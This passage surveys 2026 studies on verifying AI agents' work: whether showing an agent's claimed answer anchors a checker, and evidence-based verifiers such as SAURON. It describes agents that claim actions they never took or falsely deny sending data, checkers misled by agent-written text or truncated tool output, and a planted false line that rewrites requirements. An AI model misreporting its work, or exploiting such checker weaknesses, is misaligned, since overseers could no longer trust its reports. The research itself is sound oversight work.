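Having an agent work on a task twice allows a more direct comparison between hiding an answer and showing it. *When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) did this with data-analysis tasks in which a tool sometimes returned a false result. For example, when asked which store had the highest revenue, the tool might give the right amount with the wrong store's name. The source table remained correct, so the agent could discover the mistake by looking at the table again.

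Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted 118 tasks, and a second pass always supplied the final answer. In one version, the model made its second attempt without seeing its first answer. In another, the second pass received the first answer as an untrusted claim and had to check it against the data. A third version also showed the first answer but added a checklist of things to verify, such as units and filters.

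| Method | Success with correct tool results | Success after a false result |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 99% | 89% |
| Fresh second attempt | 99% | 100% |
| First answer shown as a claim | 92% | 90% |
| First answer shown, with checklist | 98% | 97% |

After a false result, the fresh attempt scored 10 points higher than the pass that saw the first answer, with a 95% interval of 5 to 16 points. Showing the first answer lowered the score almost as much when the tool had returned nothing false (middle column), which suggests that anchoring doesn't explain the gap. After a false result, only about 1% of these runs ended with the false answer.

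The scoring program may account for much of the gap. Two people rated a subset of 20 tasks and found that both methods had succeeded on all of them after a false result. The program had given the fresh attempts full marks but credited only 80% of the answers from the pass that saw the first answer. It seems to have misread some final answers that also discussed an earlier one.

The fresh attempt also had an advantage unrelated to hiding the first answer. The experimenters falsified only the first suitable tool result in each run, so the tools usually returned correct data by the second attempt. The pass that saw the first answer could also get this data, and the people's ratings suggest that that pass generally used it.

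Tao and Yin ran a more controlled test on 24 tasks from three public datasets, with two trials of each. Some second passes reviewed a saved record of the first pass, including its false evidence, while others started afresh. When the second pass had correct data, the fresh attempts succeeded in all 48 trials and the reviews in 47 of 48. When its data was false too, both failed every time. In this setting, having correct data mattered far more than whether the checker had seen the earlier answer.

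These tasks had short, definite answers that a checker could confirm or reject with one look at the right table. Zhou's judges had no tools and had to decide from the proposed answer and their own arithmetic. The two studies are compatible if seeing a claim does the most harm when the checker has neither found evidence to compare it with nor been made to produce its own answer first.

### What is lost when the claim is hidden?

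An agent's account can show a checker where to look. Tao and Yin point out that a first answer can focus a check as well as anchor it. If an agent says it corrected the dates in a particular column, the checker can go straight there. Without the account, it has to find the change itself or repeat the whole task. Repeating the task can be slow, though in their experiment a fresh second attempt took only slightly longer than checking the first answer (36 seconds compared with 34). Either method took about twice as long as a single attempt.

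A reviewer that can't see earlier work may also duplicate it. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the same 30 pieces of work once or twice, always in separate sessions. F1 was 0.38 after one review. After two, it was 0.30 if the second reviewer saw questions and answers from the first round and 0.26 if it saw nothing from the first round. Second reviews found a few more planted errors but added many false alarms.

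The scoring exaggerates how much the second reviewer lost by not seeing the first review. Reporting an error that the first review had already found counted against precision, and a reviewer that hasn't seen that review can't avoid doing so. Without duplicates, the average counts give scores of about 0.41 for one review, 0.37 when the second reviewer sees the first review, and 0.35 when it doesn't. One review still does best, but hiding the first review lowers the score by about 0.02 instead of 0.04. The version with the first review hidden also had only one run, compared with three for the others.

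Developers should distinguish the agent's claims from the user's request. Song found that withholding the request changed the F1 of reviewers from other model families by between −0.2 and +3.0 points, but didn't test whether these differences were more than chance. Many of the planted errors, such as wrong facts and contradictions, were visible without the request. But a checker that doesn't know a migration was supposed to leave the fax field empty can't tell that the agent was wrong to fill it in.

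Hiding the closing message also hides honest reports of failure, which Advani found in many of the failed runs. The checker then has to find faults that the agent had already disclosed. A developer could instead show the message after the checker has recorded its verdict, and allow the verdict to change only from pass to fail, and only if the agent admitted failure. None of these experiments tested that arrangement. It would prevent a false claim of success from influencing the verdict, but an agent that wrongly reported failure could still make the checker reject good work.

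## How can a checker test claims against evidence?

A report on a month's spending can take many acceptable forms, so a checker can't simply compare it with its own answer. It can instead split the task into requirements and look for evidence on each one. But even a checker with tools may not base its verdict on this evidence, as shown by the one that confirmed the migration and then deferred to the expert. Several designs from 2026 therefore set rules for what counts as evidence and how it determines the verdict.

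### One false claim, step by step

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker called SAURON. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent replies "Done—report updated." The trace contains 51 events, and a rubric lists 30 criteria. One requires the Amazon total in the report to match the account data. For each criterion, SAURON returns "met" or "unmet" and lists the evidence it used.

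A small model first groups criteria likely to need the same evidence and writes a short summary of the run. The summary can guide the search but doesn't count as evidence. Another model, the investigator, then works through each group. It starts with the request, the criteria and an excerpt of the agent's closing message. It has to query the trace and the final state (the data and files that exist after the run), and each query returns at most 24,000 characters.

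The investigator submits each finding as a claim with the location of its source. A separate step retrieves the passage at that location. A program tests exact claims, such as that the stored savings goal is $20,000. For claims that need interpretation, another model call decides whether the passage fully supports the claim. This call receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it.

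In the example from Sanayei and colleagues, the investigator proposes the false claim that the agent emailed the report. The system can't retrieve the cited source, so it rejects the claim and tells the investigator why. The investigator can then search for a real email. If it finds none, it can claim that the agent never called the email tool, which a program tests against every recorded call. If the claim passes, the investigator can cite it in a verdict of "unmet". A final step accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it.

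The false claim could also come from the agent. If the agent writes "I emailed the report" in its closing message, the investigator can cite that message to support the claim that the agent reported sending an email. That claim is true and would pass the check, but it doesn't show that the agent sent one. The investigator's instructions forbid it to pass a criterion solely because the agent claimed success, but this works only if the model follows them. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text written by an agent can mislead the parts of SAURON that rely on models.

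### Results on human-labelled work

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 personal-assistant runs by Claude Opus 4.8, with 2,586 criteria. Two people labelled each criterion and agreed on 95%, and a senior annotator settled the rest. The table compares SAURON with four existing checkers, all using GPT-5.6 Sol. F1 here measures how well a checker finds the unmet criteria. The error rates are approximate because they assume exactly 30% of the criteria were unmet, while the paper gives the figure as "roughly 30%".

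| Checker | Sees besides the closing message | F1 | Unmet criteria passed | Met criteria failed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | State and trace | 0.96 | 3% | 2% | $2.98 |
| Gandalf | State | 0.92 | 6% | 4% | $3.88 |
| Archipelago | State changes | 0.92 | 8% | 4% | $20.58 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trace | 0.52 | 14% | 60% | $2.35 |
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.65 | 17% | 31% | $0.76 |

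SAURON made about half as many errors of each kind as Gandalf, so it was better at telling met criteria from unmet ones, not just stricter. Part of its advantage came from seeing the trace. Its lead was larger on the 411 criteria about how the agent did the work (F1 of 0.97 compared with Gandalf's 0.90) than on the 2,175 criteria about the result (0.96 compared with 0.93).

SAURON also had the highest F1 with each of the seven other models tested. With the small GPT-5.6 Luna, it scored 0.91 at 8 cents per run, almost matching Gandalf with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $3.88.

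With GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON disagreed with the human labels on 65 criteria. All but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion, so better evidence wouldn't settle them. For example, one criterion gave a billing date as May 22, 2026, and SAURON failed a report that said only "May 22".

### Invented claims and false denials

The second test used 637 pairs of runs, 49 for each of 13 types of fault. One run in each pair contained a planted fault, and the other was a matching control without it. SAURON detected 97% of the faults and gave a wrong verdict on 2% of the controls.

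Two types directly test false statements by an agent:

| Type | Faulty run | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | Closing message claims an action the agent never took | Closing message claims an action that the trace confirms |
| False denial | Closing message denies sending anything externally, but the trace shows that the agent did | Same denial, and the trace shows no such action |

SAURON's score, its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, was between 0.90 and 1.00 for both invented claims and false denials. With 49 pairs, that means at most five wrong verdicts out of 98 for each type.

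These pairs test whether a checker can tell true statements from false ones. They don't measure anchoring, because the experimenters never removed a false statement while leaving the work unchanged. Each pair also came with a criterion that covered the fault, such as whether the agent had performed the action it claimed. An ordinary rubric may have no such criterion, and SAURON checks only the criteria in the rubric.

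When the experimenters gave Gandalf and Autorubric the full trace, Gandalf detected 74% of faults with 7% false alarms, and Autorubric detected 84% with 13%. SAURON cost 21 cents per verdict, compared with 99 cents for Gandalf and 26 cents for Autorubric.

Autorubric scored −0.94 on faults where the stored data contradicted the agent's report, which means it passed almost all the faulty runs and failed almost all the controls. It couldn't see the stored data, so it should have treated faulty runs and controls alike and scored about 0. Some other difference in the text must have separated them. Counting this type of fault as 0 would raise Autorubric's average score from 0.71 to 0.78, still well below SAURON's 0.95.

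Sanayei and colleagues built both SAURON and these two tests. They developed SAURON on 50 other runs from the same collection and finalized its prompts before testing, which reduces the risk that they tuned it to the answers. But the systems they compared it with used their default instructions, and every run came from one agent doing one kind of work.

The third test, TRAIL, is an outside benchmark of 148 traces in which people marked real errors. SAURON again did best, but its scores were much lower than on planted faults. On general research tasks, it found 73% of the marked error locations, compared with 55% for the next best checker, and it found both the location and the type of error in 44% of cases. On software tasks, it found 43% of the locations, and both location and type in 10% of cases. Ruling out a type of error can require reading a whole trace, so SAURON lost its cost advantage,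 at $841 compared with $441 and $405 for its rivals.

### Which parts of SAURON matter?

The experimenters removed or replaced one part at a time on a smaller set of 860 criteria, where the full system scored 0.96.

| Change | Effect on F1 | Cost relative to the full system |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the trace | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Whole trace in the prompt instead of queries | +0.01 | 3.03 |
| No summary of the run | 0.00 | 1.15 |
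| No check of interpretive claims | −0.03 | 0.66 |
| No program for exact claims (a model checks them) | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| No check of any claims | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| A separate investigation for each criterion | −0.01 | 1.63 |

Access to the trace mattered most, but 354 of the 860 verdicts involved the fault pairs, where many of the faults appear only in the trace. Putting the whole trace in the prompt, including everything the agent wrote, didn't lower the score, so the queries seem to save money rather than protect the investigator from the agent's claims.

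Checking claims separately added 0.03 to F1. The full system made few errors, so removing this check probably increased the number of errors by more than half. The published results for this change combine all the criteria, so it is unknown whether the check helps specifically against an agent's false statements. The tests also didn't include an earlier verdict in the investigator's prompt, so they don't show whether SAURON would resist the false expert's note.

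### Letting a program decide the verdict

In SAURON, models still judge whether the evidence supports a verdict. Models have less control in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They choose the checks, run them and review the results, but a program with fixed rules calculates the verdict, so no model can award a pass.

Before the run, one model writes the list of requirements from the user's task and basic information about the environment. It sees neither the agent's work nor the agent's account of it, so the agent can't replace the task with an easier one, such as passing the tests it was given. A second model looks for missing or unnecessarily strict requirements. Other models then propose a check for each requirement, run it and review the result.

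The program distinguishes evidence in the agent's trace from evidence in the finished work. In the migration example, the 200-row requirement would come from the user's request. If the list required evidence from the finished work for it, a row count in the agent's trace would not be enough, and a model would have to count the rows in the new database. If all the evidence for the final result comes from the trace, the program returns "unverified", even when every check succeeded.

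Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where it had to choose the best of five recorded runs for each of 89 tasks. The choice mattered for 36 tasks, where some runs had passed the benchmark's tests and others had failed. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the new system got credit on 30 of these tasks, compared with 24 for a checker that scored the runs from their traces. That checker's developers had reported a result equivalent to about 28 tasks with another model.

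The scoring may favor the new system, which got credit if a successful run was among the top-ranked ones, even if it tied with a failed one. Ties are more likely with a few verdict levels than with fine-grained scores, and the paper doesn't report how many there were. A developer who had to submit a single run could do worse than 30 of 36.

Sun and colleagues also let an agent use the system while working. The agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks with it and 63 without it. It also solved 45 of 50 software security tasks, compared with 37 without the system, and 11 of 12 hard mathematics problems, compared with 8. Across all three sets, 30 tasks were solved only with the checker and 9 only without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the checker could send the agent back to keep working in the mathematics and Terminal-Bench tests, and it made runs take about ten times as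 long. Without a comparison that gave the agent the same extra time, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the checking itself.

Checking a finished run is also slow. It took tens of minutes, while each run took the agent about three minutes and cost 2 cents. The trace-reading checker took seconds for each comparison.

The rule that no model can award a pass doesn't prevent false passes, because models still decide what to check and which evidence is good enough. One task asked for the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. The agent calculated the ranking wrongly, and the checker confirmed the answer by comparing it with that calculation. When a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, took over every checking role, the system withheld a full pass. But both models passed a faulty database repair after using the agent's repaired database as the reference. They also rejected a good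 program because it imported a standard module that the task hadn't named.

### Turning requirements into code

Some requirements are precise enough for a program to check directly. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on invented business tasks, each with two requirements and three settings to choose. One agent read the request and passed instructions to two others, and a fourth combined their proposals into a decision.

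The first agent had to copy each requirement word for word from the request and translate it into a formula. For example, "the two budgets must not exceed 10 in total" could become a limit on the sum of two settings. A program discarded any requirement whose quotation didn't appear in the request, then signed the list so that later changes could be detected. At the end, it tested the decision against every formula.

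Chen and colleagues compared this program with a model checker on the same runs by Qwen3-8B. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement, the program flagged 48 (79%) and the model checker 36 (59%). The model checker also raised 12 more false alarms on 28 correct decisions. The program added about 25% to the tokens used in a run without any check, compared with 51% for the model checker.

A program can still miss a violation if the list is wrong. When the researchers supplied a correct list, no decision that broke a requirement went through. Results varied widely when the models wrote the lists. The table compares a setup that uses ordinary instructions and no final check with one that uses signed lists and the program. The last column shows the results when the request also contains one false line, which withdraws, rewrites or omits a requirement.

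| Model | Bad decisions, no attack: no check → signed list | Good decisions, no attack: no check → signed list | Bad decisions with signed list after false line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% → 15% | 44% → 44% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3% → 11% | 97% → 64% | 64% |
| gemma-4-12b | 8% → 17% | 92% → 78% | 97% |

For Qwen, the program blocked many bad decisions but didn't increase the share of good ones, so much of the gain came from refusing to act. The other two models made few mistakes without a check, and the errors in their lists did more harm than the program prevented. They also made too few bad decisions to show whether the program caught more of them than the model checker did.

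A false line in the request passes the quotation test because the quoted words do appear in the text the agent received. Signing then protects the false requirement. Chen and colleagues later designed stricter checks to run before signing, which would have blocked every bad decision caused by these lines. But they wrote some of the rules with these attacks in mind, and the checks would also have refused 46%, 11% and 22% of ordinary requests for the three models.

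### When the evidence leaves something out

A checker can examine the right evidence and still be misled if a tool's output is incomplete. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied this problem in a working research assistant for a historical archive. One search matched 4,772 documents but returned only the first 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that reported a total of 20 would be wrong, but its answer would seem to match the output.

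Jeffries wrote 30 false answers, each based on tool output that omitted a relevant fact. The missing fact was how much of the archive the tool had searched, how many results it had dropped, or whether a page number was an estimate. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then judged each answer against the output. They accepted the false answers in all 90 verdicts when the output omitted the fact, and in none of the 90 when the output stated it.

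Besides the missing fact, the complete output sometimes included an instruction, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so the test measures the combined effect of both. Clearer wording helped much less when agents confused document numbers with the numbers of scanned pages. For ten such answers, false acceptances fell only from 60% to 47%.

Another test used 46 false answers that agents had actually written, with two verdicts on each. Jeffries varied both the question and the evidence.

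| Question to the checker | Tool output only | Missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% accepted | 61% accepted |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% accepted | 0% accepted |

Asking a checker whether an answer was correct didn't help if the checker lacked the necessary facts. Giving it the facts helped only partly if it was asked whether the output supported the answer, because it could reasonably ignore facts from outside the output.

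SAURON checks whether a cited passage supports a claim. If the passage says "Found 20 document(s)", this check might accept the claim that the archive holds 20, even if it holds more. SAURON could find the error if its investigator can query the archive, but not if the search output is the only record. Most of SAURON's own searches also return only 20 matches by default. To address this, Sanayei and colleagues mark shortened output and don't accept an empty search as proof that something is absent.

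These faults can be cheap to find and fix. The model calls for Jeffries's main experiment and its pilots cost $74 in total. A coding model found similar omissions in two widely used open-source agent systems by comparing the tools' code with their output.

### Which requirements can a program settle?

A program can check that a company kept its logs for 24 months, but it can't settle whether a disclosure is adequate. Some rules contain both kinds of requirement. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but somebody has to judge whether a conflict is material. A program that only looked for a mention of a conflict would approve disclosures that nobody had properly assessed.

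Rhodes tested whether models can tell these requirements apart. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B labelled 832 requirements from six sources as either suitable for a program or needing judgment. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, scoring 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On financial guidance and the EU's AI Act, agreement fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

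On rules for a working credit agent, each of the four models wrongly labeled between 29% and 71% of the requirements that needed judgment as ones a program could check. These rules often mention data fields such as "customer_consent_logged", which may make them look more mechanical than they are. GPT-4o made this mistake least often on the financial and legal texts, at 1%, but most often on the agent's rules.

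The percentages for the agent's rules are based on only 24 requirements, so they represent 7 to 17 mistakes. A model also supplied the reference labels for the real rules. Agreement was again low, at 0.34 to 0.48, in a separate test on 53 financial rules that a person had sorted, so the difficulty doesn't depend entirely on the model's labels.

Using several models helped less when they made the same mistake, as the models in Zhou's panel did. When all four said that a program could settle whether a requirement was met, they were right 97% of the time on the financial and legal texts but only 83% on the agent's rules. More detailed instructions made the models agree more often without making them more accurate.

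Rhodes therefore proposes testing the program instead of trusting the label. If all the models consider a requirement suitable, one of them writes a program to check it. The program must use data that the agent can't alter, give a different result when the relevant data changes, and give the same result when only the wording changes. These tests rejected most of the requirements that the models had wrongly approved, but also left fewer requirements for programs to settle.
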